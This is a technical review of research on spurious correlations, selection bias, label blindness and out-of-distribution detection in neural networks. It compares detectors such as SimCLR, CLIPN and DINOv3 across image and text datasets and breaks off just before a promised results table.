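Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that a milder filter can also do damage. For this test, they selected unaltered texts from three collections so that a second feature agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. In the formula above, q was about 0.43 and 0.11. They trained an output layer on a frozen language model, DistilBERT, and tested it on texts in which the feature always disagreed with the label.

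| Task | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy when the feature disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 84.3% | 54.4% |
| Topic of a news article | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| Thriller or romance? | 79.4% | 20.9% |

Since DistilBERT was frozen, the filter can't have removed anything from its representation. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained an output layer with a penalty for using features whose link to the label differed between the two halves of the data. This layer reached 70.1% on the film descriptions in which the feature disagreed, so the signal was available in the representation. Their experiment shows that filtering can make an output layer rely on a shortcut, but it can't show whether an encoder trained on the same texts would have become blind to the signal.

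### Correlations that nobody intended

Data can be selected before anyone deliberately filters them. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) counts every decision not to take a photograph as part of the selection. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same point about text, since a model learns only from the samples that entered its dataset. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies selection bias as the source of all spurious correlations that arise from sampling.

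Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed in *Detection of Abusive Language* that the way abusive tweets are collected can mislead a classifier. Random samples of tweets contain very little abuse, with estimates between 0.1% and 3%, so researchers who need examples often search for words that tend to accompany it. Waseem and Hovy built a widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets this way. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist, so words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

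Authorship was a second nuisance in the collection, since more than 70% of its sexist tweets came from two accounts and 99% of its racist tweets came from one. A classifier could do well by learning those accounts' habits. Within the collection, removing just 25 topic words lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 80.5 to 74.7. When Wiegand and colleagues trained on this collection and tested on five others, the scores were between 53 and 62. Differences in what each collection counts as abuse may explain some of that drop, but they don't affect the football test.

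People who write examples can introduce the same kind of bias. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, represent their habits as a filter that rejects examples with a certain feature and a certain label with probability r. For instance, a dataset of film reviews may end up with too few negative reviews that contain the word "amazing". If the word is equally common with both labels before the filter, the share of reviews containing it that are positive becomes

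p(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r)

This is the formula for q again, with r = 1 − q. At r = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. More data from the same source won't bring it back to 50%, but will make the bias easier to detect. At this r, the expected share is significantly above 50% in a one-sided test at the 5% level once the word has appeared about 1,000 times.

Gardner and colleagues applied such a test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many ordinary words were significantly associated with one of the three answers. They then gave a trained model single words as input. The model's probability for an answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that answer than for weakly associated words. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is a simplified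 account of how the associations arose, but the effect on the model doesn't depend on that account.

Medical image datasets can lack a whole combination of diagnosis and visual feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports counts from an archive of skin photographs. Coloured patches attached to the skin appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases and none of the 2,513 malignant ones. In these data, a patch therefore rules out cancer, and the absence of a patch raises the probability of cancer from 12% to 21%. Knowing whether a patch is present provides about 0.10 bits of information about the diagnosis. Rulers have a weaker link to the diagnosis, in the opposite direction. By a rough count in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), they appear in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks trained on the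 images still learned to use them.

Selection can also distort test data. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, they matched it to the original using the share of annotators who accepted each picture's label. That share depends on both the picture and the label. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (2022) therefore treats the matching as selection on a collider, which can create a new dependence between pictures and labels.

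A filter can strengthen a shortcut even if it uses neither the nuisance nor the label directly. To save computation, developers sometimes train on a small subset of their data, chosen by how difficult each example is for a model trained on the full set. If that model relies on a shortcut, examples that contradict the shortcut will seem difficult. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on pictures of cars in which another object usually indicates the type of car. It measures the link between the object and the type on a scale where, with two equally common types, 1 means no link and 2 means that some object appears with only one type. A random tenth of the data scored 1.92, the easiest tenth scored 2.0, and the hardest tenth scored 1.54.

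A weaker correlation didn't always produce a better classifier. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% of examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest. But on a collection of online comments, the hardest 40% gave 63.0% and a random 40% gave 77.4%. Dharmasiri and colleagues also compared small subsets of Waterbirds and of the car pictures that had the same number of examples from each combination of label and nuisance. With the correlation identical, choosing the hardest examples within each combination gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. Difficult examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, so a filter that removes a shortcut can also leave a network with poor examples of the signal.

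## Must a blind representation fail on new data?

Yang, Yu and Desell describe their result as a guarantee that detectors trained without labels will miss new labels. They argue that an ideal encoder trained on filtered data is blind to the label in the whole population, and that no detector can recognise a held-out label from a blind representation. They are right about detectors, but their claim about encoders needs an assumption that they don't state.

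### From zero information to a chance-level score

Suppose I(y2;z) = 0 over the whole population, including the inputs that the filter removed. Then z is independent of y2, so

p(z | y2 kept) = p(z | y2 held out)

A detector computes its score from z, so its scores have the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs. Its AUROC is exactly 50%, and its FPR95 is 95%. This applies to every score, even one fitted using examples of the held-out labels.

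The argument covers only adjacent OOD inputs, since a detector may still flag a picture of a car without any information about expressions.

### What the training data leave open

By Corollary 3.3, an ideal encoder has no information about the label within the filtered data. But the training loss is an average over the filtered data, so it does not constrain the encoder's output on any other input.

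Suppose the task is to name the person and the training photographs show only unsmiling faces, so x2 = 0. Encoder A outputs x1 for every photograph. Encoder B outputs x1 when x2 = 0 and a third value, 2, when x2 = 1. The two encoders give identical outputs on the training data, so both are sufficient and minimal there. In the population, A's output contains no information about the smile, while B's contains one bit. A detector that flags any output absent from training therefore flags every smiling face when it uses B and none when it uses A.

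Corollary 3.3 doesn't cover features that are constant in training, but the same thing can happen with three expressions. Suppose neutral, smiling and frowning faces are equally common for both people. If a filter removes the frowns, expression still varies in training. The four encoders below all output just the name for neutral and smiling faces, and differ only on frowns.

| Encoder | Output for Ann frowning | Output for Ben frowning | I(x2;z) in the population | AUROC of the best possible score | AUROC when flagging outputs absent from training |
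|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | Ben | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| B | other | other | 0.92 bits | 100% | 100% |
| C | Ann, marked | Ben, marked | 0.92 bits | 100% | 100% |
| D | Ben | Ben | 0.25 bits | 75% | 50% |

All four encoders have the same bottleneck loss, because the extra outputs of B and C never occur in training and so don't increase the size of the representation. Encoder C also identifies people correctly when they frown, so even perfect performance on the training task across the whole population doesn't imply blindness. Encoder D has some information about frowns, but a detector could use it only if its designer knew that D outputs Ben for frowning faces.

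The gap is in the proof of Corollary 3.3. Yang, Yu and Desell correctly show that z has no information about the expression within the filtered data. They then conclude that z has none in the unfiltered population either, on the grounds that the expression is independent of the person in both. Encoders B, C and D are counterexamples. To close the gap, one has to assume that the encoder treats unseen expressions like seen ones:

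p(z | x1, held-out x2) = p(z | x1, kept x2)

Failure is certain if the encoder's input contains no information about the feature x2, for instance because a program crops out the mouth and eyebrows. It is fairly plausible if training included many values of x2 and the held-out value resembles them, since a network that has learned to ignore the differences between six expressions may well ignore a seventh. It is least plausible if x2 was constant in training, because nothing in the data then rewards the network for ignoring it.

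A one-line encoder shows what can happen in that case. Let z = w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x2 is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and suppose x2 is 0 in every training photograph. The gradient for w2 is proportional to x2, so it is always zero, and w2 keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, every smile still shifts z by 0.3 after training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves more generally that gradient updates do not change a linear encoder's response in any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. However, many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With the same training data, this would bring w2 towards zero and make the encoder blind to the smile.

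### How trained networks respond to unseen values

Real networks often respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs, such as noisy pictures and sketches of familiar objects. The easier it was for a separate small model to distinguish the shifted inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. That constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data.

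Kang and colleagues traced the cause in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that overlapped less with the directions that later layers' weights respond to. The signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. Such a network resembles encoder B, which gives all unfamiliar inputs the same unusual output. But the effect grew with the size of the shift, and a new expression on an ordinary face is a small shift. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to fool a network.

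A network can also represent a new class much like one it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the features of dogs and cats largely overlapped. To recognise cats, the classifier only had to separate them from vehicles, and features that do this are likely to be present in dogs too. The assumption behind the guarantee seems to hold approximately here, although a low AUROC from one detector can't confirm it.

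Li and colleagues therefore also trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features from larger ImageNet networks. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses the features, but a nonlinear detector might still reduce it. They also found a problem like that of encoder D. Keeping only the feature directions that best exposed one OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one example network, the directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. Without OOD examples, a designer can't tell which directions to keep.

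In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors flag a change in a feature that was constant in training. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether detectors could detect ink marks. Ink doesn't change the diagnosis, so the photographs with ink have no new label. A score based on the distance to the nearest training photographs in feature space reached an AUROC of about 86% for red ink, which resembles the lesions, and 70% for green, purple and black ink.

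To check whether the resemblance mattered, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. With ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect. So a network's response to something absent from training depends partly on which features it learned for the training task.

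Although detection was poor, the ink may have affected the skin classifiers. Their accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink, but those photographs may have been harder for other reasons. The detection scores were part of the problem, because ink colour tended to shift the features in directions where they already varied widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. Anthony and colleagues used colour charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour. Removing these directions narrowed the gap between ink colours for several detectors.

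Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *COSTARR* that small weights learned in training suppress features that would help distinguish known from unknown classes. Their detector, which uses the features both before and after this weighting, outperformed earlier methods.

A designer can also try to rule out blindness when building the encoder. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which an encoder maps OOD inputs to the same region as ID inputs, and discourages it with a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

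K_L · d(x,x′) ≤ d(z,z′) ≤ K_U · d(x,x′)

Here d is a distance between two inputs or between their representations, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from having the same representation. But if d compares pixels, a frown changes a photograph much less than replacing the person does, so the bound guarantees only a small distance between the representations of the same person's frowning and neutral faces.

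*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports experiments in which bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not reliably prevent collapse, and some features that the task didn't need disappeared completely. Keeping such features can also hurt performance, as it did when the network was forced to represent colour in a test on coloured digits.

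### Will inputs with new labels appear?

Blindness to a label is a danger for a detector only if inputs with new values of that label appear. Yang, Yu and Desell state in Theorem 4.1 that, for any labelling with at least two labels and any finite random training set, the probability that a random new input has a label absent from the training set is above zero.

If a particular training set already contains every label, that probability is exactly zero. The theorem is therefore true only as an average over all the training sets that the sampling could have produced. If label i has probability p_i and the training set has n independent draws, the average is

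P(new label) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

For two equally common labels, this is 1/2^n. With 1,000 draws it is about 1 in 10^301, which is negligible.

Many rare labels together can make the risk substantial. A label that occurs once in 1,000 inputs on average is missing from about 37% of training sets of 1,000 inputs. One such label adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the probability that the next input has a label not seen in training, because the next input is unlikely to have that label. But if there are 1,000 labels, all this rare, the probability is about 37%.

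The theorem's title refers to "overlapping" OOD data, but the proof shows only that a new label can appear. It does not establish whether inputs with that label resemble the training inputs in other respects.

Yang, Yu and Desell's stronger argument is that real data are almost never a random sample of what a system will meet. Collecting more data today can't add diseases that don't exist yet, and they conclude that images of such diseases will overlap heavily with the training images. But the overlap depends on the disease, since one that looks unlike any known condition may be easy to flag. The date of collection does no harm in their example of Second World War aircraft, because nobody will build a new type.

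### Can a detector learn from known classes alone?

Even if z keeps the whole input, developers usually have to build a detector without examples of the new labels. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a specified collection, the same algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule when trained on enough ID data.

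They proved that detection is not learnable if some pair in the collection overlaps and the share of OOD inputs is unknown. The proof assumes that one available rule is perfect on the ID inputs and another is perfect on the OOD inputs, as accepting everything and rejecting everything are. A blind representation is the extreme case of overlap. With encoder A, if 10% of new inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything and is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are OOD, the best rule rejects everything. The training data are the same in both cases, so the choice of rule can't be learned from them. Knowing the share would settle the choice, but at 50% every rule is wrong half the time.

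If each photograph has only one correct expression, the photographs themselves don't overlap in this sense, but the training data may still not reveal which ones are ID. Suppose there are a million possible images, a random half are ID, and a detector learns from 1,000 of them. Almost all the remaining images are about equally likely to be ID or OOD, so no detector can do much better than chance, even though a perfect rule exists.

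Fang and colleagues proved that fully connected neural networks can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that for continuous inputs, no algorithm of any kind works for all non-overlapping pairs, even if it can use any rule and draw as much training data as each pair requires. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the available rules include a perfect detector and are simple enough for ordinary classification.

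These results rule out a detector that works for every pair of distributions, but detection is possible under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues considered the case where only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. They proved that detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule is nearly as good as possible both on the ID inputs and on every kind of OOD input that could accompany them.

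Garov and Chaudhuri assume instead that every OOD input lies farther than some known distance τ from all ID inputs. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, they can say in advance how many examples are enough.

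Whether this helps with expressions depends on the representation the detector uses to measure distance. In raw pixels, a photograph of Ann frowning may be closer to one of Ann with a neutral face than a photograph of Ben is. τ then has to be small, so the detector needs a training photograph very close to almost every face it should accept. With encoder B or C, frowns have their own outputs, so a few training photographs of each person are enough. With encoder A, the distance between a frown and a neutral face is zero, so more training data can't help.

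## Do models trained without labels recognise that a class is new?

The theory does not settle how a real network responds to a class it has never seen. Yang, Yu and Desell studied this with their adjacent test, which uses classes held out of the same dataset as the OOD inputs. Detectors trained without labels scored close to chance on faces and cars, and one did somewhat better on food. A classifier trained with labels beat them on all three. The low scores are consistent with label blindness but have other possible explanations. Much larger models trained without labels have since done well on some unfamiliar classes.

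### Three datasets with a quarter of the classes missing

Yang, Yu and Desell tried three random splits of each dataset, holding out a quarter of the classes each time. They resized every picture to 64 × 64 pixels.

The Faces dataset has seven expressions, so each split could hold out only one or two of them. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, as specific as the 2012 Tesla Model S. About half of the photographs are for training. Food-101 has 101 dishes, each with 750 training photographs and 250 test photographs. Some of the training labels are wrong.

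The baseline was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with labels to classify the remaining classes. It flagged a picture when the highest probability it gave to any class was low, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed. Two other ResNet-50s were trained without labels, one with SimCLR and one by predicting rotations. For these two, a picture's score was its distance in the representation from either a nearby training picture or the average of all the training pictures (a Mahalanobis distance).

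A fourth detector used a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures like those in its training data. The detector hides parts of a test picture in a checkerboard pattern and has the model fill them in. It does this ten times and measures how much the results differ from the original, on the assumption that the model will restore pictures from a new class less accurately.

The last detector, CLIPN, needed no training on the three datasets. It builds on OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar representations. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes (zero-shot classification). CLIPN adds a second text encoder for negated descriptions, so it can also estimate whether a picture does not show a given class. Yang, Yu and Desell tried three ways to turn its outputs into a score: the highest class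 probability (MSP); "compete to win" (CTW), which checks the negated description of the best-matching class; and "agree to differ" (ATD), which combines the outputs for all classes.

The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
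| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN, CTW | 47.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| CLIPN, ATD | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

Even the classifier trained with labels detected new classes poorly, with an FPR95 of 88% on Faces, 89% on Cars and 81% on Food. SimCLR's FPR95 was between 89% and 95%, and rotation prediction's was about 95%, which is chance level.

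The results were better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten broad classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 narrower classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 71.4 | 48.1 |

Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that SimCLR is better at learning the relevant features in these datasets, and that the classes look less alike than expressions or car models do.

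SimCLR did best when the OOD inputs came from another dataset. After training on Faces, Cars or Food, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged CIFAR pictures with an AUROC between 98.1% and 99.8%. The networks had therefore learned something, but perhaps not much, because the detector may have relied on blur alone. CIFAR pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, so they become blurred when enlarged to 64 × 64. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) avoided this problem in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* by shrinking all pictures to 32 × 32 before enlarging them. With a larger pretrained network, they still separated celebrity faces from CIFAR pictures with an AUROC of at least 99.7%. Zero-shot methods also do well on such tests. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports averages of 99.6% with Food-101 as the familiar data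 and 99.97% with Stanford Cars.

### Are the low scores due to blindness?

A strictly blind representation gives an AUROC of exactly 50% for every score. SimCLR's AUROC of 64.4% on Food, with a spread of 0.8 points over the three splits, therefore rules out strict blindness there. An AUROC reliably below 50% would also rule it out, because reversing the score would give a detector that is better than chance. CLIPN's 44.2% on Faces may be such a case, but with three splits of seven expressions, a difference of a few points from 50% could be due to chance.

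Approximate blindness remains possible on Faces and Cars. Yang, Yu and Desell write that where a method did no better than guessing, its representation likely contains little information about the label, but they didn't measure this directly. After every pass through the training data, they probed the representation with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they kept the version of the network that did best. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes would give a minimum for I(y2;z) through Fano's inequality, but they don't report it. If the classifier used the class labels, as seems likely, this selection also favoured versions with more label information, so the networks weren't produced entirely without labels.

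The detection scores can't replace that measurement, because a distance-based detector can fail even when the representation determines the label perfectly. Suppose an encoder places three equally common classes at −2, 0 and 2 on a line. If the middle class is held out, the average of the training data is 0, so every new input lies exactly at the average and every familiar input lies 2 away. A detector that measures distance from the average would rank all the new inputs as the most normal and get an AUROC of 0%. A nearest-neighbour detector would get 100% on the same representation.

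Nearest-neighbour distances have a different weakness. If most of the numbers in a representation encode the person, background and lighting, two photographs with the same expression may be far apart, and a new expression adds little to the distance.

Barkley and colleagues show how much the choice of detector can matter. They applied two label-free detectors to the same frozen representation from a small version of DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels. On two difficult tests, a Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 70.7%, while a detector that used a small diffusion model to judge how typical a representation was averaged 61.4%. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared Mahalanobis detectors, most of which use class labels, on many pretrained networks. The same detector could work well on one network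 and fail on another. Networks with classification accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher were often no better for detection.

The networks may also have learned weak features in general. With a quarter of the classes removed, Stanford Cars has about 6,100 training pictures, or roughly 42 for each kind of car. A network that learns little about cars from so few pictures would score near chance even if its training task were closely related to the label. The pictures contain some usable information, since the classifier trained with labels reached 69.2% on them.

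A shortage of pictures can't explain all the results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of pictures, yet rotation prediction scored 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on CIFAR-100. The kind of label evidently matters, as the label blindness theory would suggest. But the CIFAR-10 score is hard for the theory to explain. If the angle is always recognisable, an ideal rotation encoder keeps only the angle, so a detector using it would score 50% on CIFAR-10 as well.

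The real network may have done better because it kept more than the minimum information, because it responded differently to classes outside its training data, or because the angle was harder to recognise in some classes than in others. Any of these would break the conditions under which the theorem guarantees failure. If the conditions don't hold on CIFAR-10, the theorem can't by itself explain why the same method fails on Faces.

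Yang, Yu and Desell never measured whether the label was independent of the training task, so they can attribute any failure to independence and any success to the task being relevant. Their experiments show that these detectors can fail badly on adjacent inputs while doing almost perfectly on distant ones. To also test the theory, researchers would need to vary the dependence between the task and the label and check whether the label information in the representation changes with it.

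### Why did CLIPN recognise new dishes but not new expressions?

CLIPN's best scores on Cars and Food were higher than those of the classifier trained with labels, but two of its three scores on Faces were below 50%. Yang, Yu and Desell looked for the cause in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of captioned web pictures that they describe as CLIPN's pretraining data. Pictures whose captions mention a BMW 3 Series or a Caesar salad resemble those in the Cars and Food datasets. Pictures captioned "angry" often show no human face; one shows a fist. They conclude that zero-shot detection fails when the pretraining data have little to do with the labels.

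This is plausible, but the evidence consists of a few example pictures. They didn't count how often captions mention facial expressions, or retrain the model with different captions. CLIPN also learned from more than CC3M. Its developers used CC3M to train the encoder for negated descriptions, but OpenAI had already trained CLIP itself on a much larger, unpublished collection, which may contain many faces with captions about their expressions.

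The label blindness theorem concerns training without labels, so it may not apply to CLIPN, which is trained on captions that often contain the label. CLIPN also receives the names of the familiar classes when it is used, so it could fail because those names match the pictures poorly, even if its representation of the pictures contains the expression.

*COOkeD* provides evidence that this happens with other data. It held out classes from collections of satellite pictures and textures, then compared two detectors that use the same frozen CLIP representation of each picture. The zero-shot detector used only the names of the familiar classes, while the other used a linear classifier trained on labelled pictures of those classes.

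| Detector | New satellite classes | New textures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 72.5% | 59.6% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's representation | 96.3% | 80.7% |

Both detectors start from the same representation, so the information that the linear classifier used was also available to the zero-shot detector. Comparing pictures with class names didn't use it well. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations of faces would show whether the same is true of expressions.

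Using a larger CLIP model helped much more with satellite images than with textures. With a common zero-shot score, the AUROC on new satellite classes rose from 66.3% for the smallest model tested to 81.3% for the largest, while on new textures it rose only from 63.2% to 65.9%. *COOkeD* includes no results for CLIPN because it could not reproduce the published ones.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CLIPN on held-out classes. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half, separating closely related classes. For instance, they put Dalmatians in the familiar half and Great Pyrenees dogs in the new half. CLIPN with the ATD score reached 77.1%, compared with 93.8% when the new classes came from other, less similar datasets.

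They also held out half of the classes in two more specialised collections, where some test pictures came from new places or years. CLIPN scored 61.6% on animals photographed by automatic cameras and 55.9% on buildings and land use in satellite pictures. None of the nine CLIP-based methods exceeded 56.5% on the satellite pictures. Even when those pictures showed familiar classes, CLIP without further training named the class correctly only 20% to 23% of the time.

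On the animal pictures, better recognition of familiar classes went with worse detection of new ones. A method that adapts CLIP using 16 labelled pictures per class raised CLIP's accuracy from 8–15% to 43–45%. The adapted model's detection AUROC was 65.5%, while a simple zero-shot score reached 76.4%. A detector's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can distinguish the classes. One possible reason is that the new classes included pictures with no animal at all, which may be easy to flag without knowing the species.

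### Do larger label-free models do better?

Yang, Yu and Desell trained each of their self-supervised networks on one small dataset. Meta trained the DINO models, also without labels, on far more varied pictures, and their representations contain a great deal of information about fine distinctions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the frozen representation identified plant and animal species in iNaturalist 2021 with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the best comparison model trained with weak supervision, such as captions. This shows that training without labels need not remove label information. The Faces and Cars experiments included no such direct measurement.

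New classes also become easier to detect as these models get larger. Barkley and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two collections of similar-looking classes, SSB-hard and NINCO, as OOD inputs. They computed the Mahalanobis distance without class labels.

| Frozen model | AUROC on SSB-hard | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DINOv3, base | 79.5% | 80.0% |
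| DINOv3, large | 86.5% | 90.8% |

As the model grew, the average gap between their two detectors shrank from 9.3 percentage points to 0.5. They found a similar improvement in language models with CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, where the detector had to flag requests whose purpose was not on a list of known ones. The same kind of detector scored 79.1% with BERT, an older language model, and 90.3% with the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The known and unknown requests came from the same dataset, which makes this test closer to the adjacent one.

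The picture tests are less strict, because the familiar and new classes came from different collections. Noda and colleagues warn that such collections may also differ in style or quality, and that detectors tend to be more sensitive to those differences than to a change of class. Some of DINOv3's success may therefore come from detecting those differences. The same caution applies to the results of Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several frozen models using all of ImageNet as the familiar data. On four other collections, a nearest-neighbour detector using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, wrongly accepted an average of 29.3% of OOD pictures as familiar. The figure for SigLIP, a model trained with captions, was 54.2%. Training DINOv2 further with ImageNet's labels made detection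 worse on three of the four collections.

Captioned training seems to work better on Cars and Food, though. *TALON* (2026) tests a related task, in which a system that has learned some classes must sort new pictures into both old and new classes. The system sorted 60.4% of the car pictures and 61.2% of the food pictures correctly when it started from CLIP, compared with 42.9% and 44.5% when it started from an early DINO model trained only on ImageNet. *TALON* attributes the difference to CLIP's training on pictures and text, but CLIP also learned from many more pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

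Training on a large, varied dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise new classes in specialised data. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested a frozen DINOv2 with nearest neighbours on collections with a single narrow subject. It wrongly accepted 79.7% of pictures from held-out classes, but only 0.9% of pictures from other domains.

The SimCLR and rotation networks were not trained on the held-out expressions, cars or dishes, but large pretrained models have probably been trained on most of the classes treated as new in these tests. Those classes are missing only from the detector's set of familiar examples. The pretrained models' high scores show that large-scale training can preserve the differences between classes that were in the training data. A disease that first appears after training is a harder case, since neither the model nor the detector has any examples of it.

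## Do classifiers trained with labels lose everything else?

Training with labels rewards a network only for representing the differences between its classes, not what they all share. A network that sorts pictures of colon tissue by type, for example, never needs to represent that its input shows tissue. If it loses that information, it may classify a photograph of a street as confidently as a tissue sample. Experiments on narrow datasets suggest that training on one kind of picture weakens a network's response to other kinds. The loss is only partial, since detectors that use these networks still do far better than chance.

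### Features that every class shares

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues divide each picture into class features, x_y, which determine its label, and domain features, x_d, which show what kind of picture it is. In satellite pictures, x_y might be the pattern of buildings and fields, and x_d might be the scale, viewing angle and sensor. A dataset is single-domain if all its classes come from the same domain.

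Their theorem has the same form as the label blindness theorem, with the class as the training task and the domain as the part that the representation loses. If x_d and x_y are independent, x_y determines the class y, and z is a minimal sufficient representation for y, then

I(x_d;z) = 0

The short proof also applies here, since I(x_d;z) ≤ I(x_d;y) + I(x_d;z|y) = 0. They call this loss of information domain feature collapse. For example, they suggest that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

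They describe the collapse as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. If the domain is constant in the training data, its mutual information with any representation is zero on that data, even when the representation is a full copy of the image. As with held-out labels, the training loss doesn't constrain how the encoder responds to unfamiliar inputs, such as a chest X-ray or a handwritten digit. The theorem shows that a classifier can discard information about the domain without doing worse on its training task, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

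Yang and colleagues present their proof as the first theoretical explanation of why detectors fail after single-domain training. Jinjing, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already made the broader argument, in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that optimising a classifier can discard information that OOD detection needs. They proposed an extra training term to counteract this and reported that it consistently improved detection.

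### Eleven narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on 11 single-subject datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite pictures, clothing, food, rubbish, diseased leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. In each dataset, they held out a third of the classes as adjacent OOD inputs, and they repeated this with five random splits. They took out-of-domain inputs from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, street numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

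Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks on the remaining classes: a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and a small DINOv2. For comparison, they ran a nearest-neighbour detector on the same DINOv2 with its weights frozen. The table gives averages in per cent over ten of the datasets. They left out the rocks dataset as an outlier.

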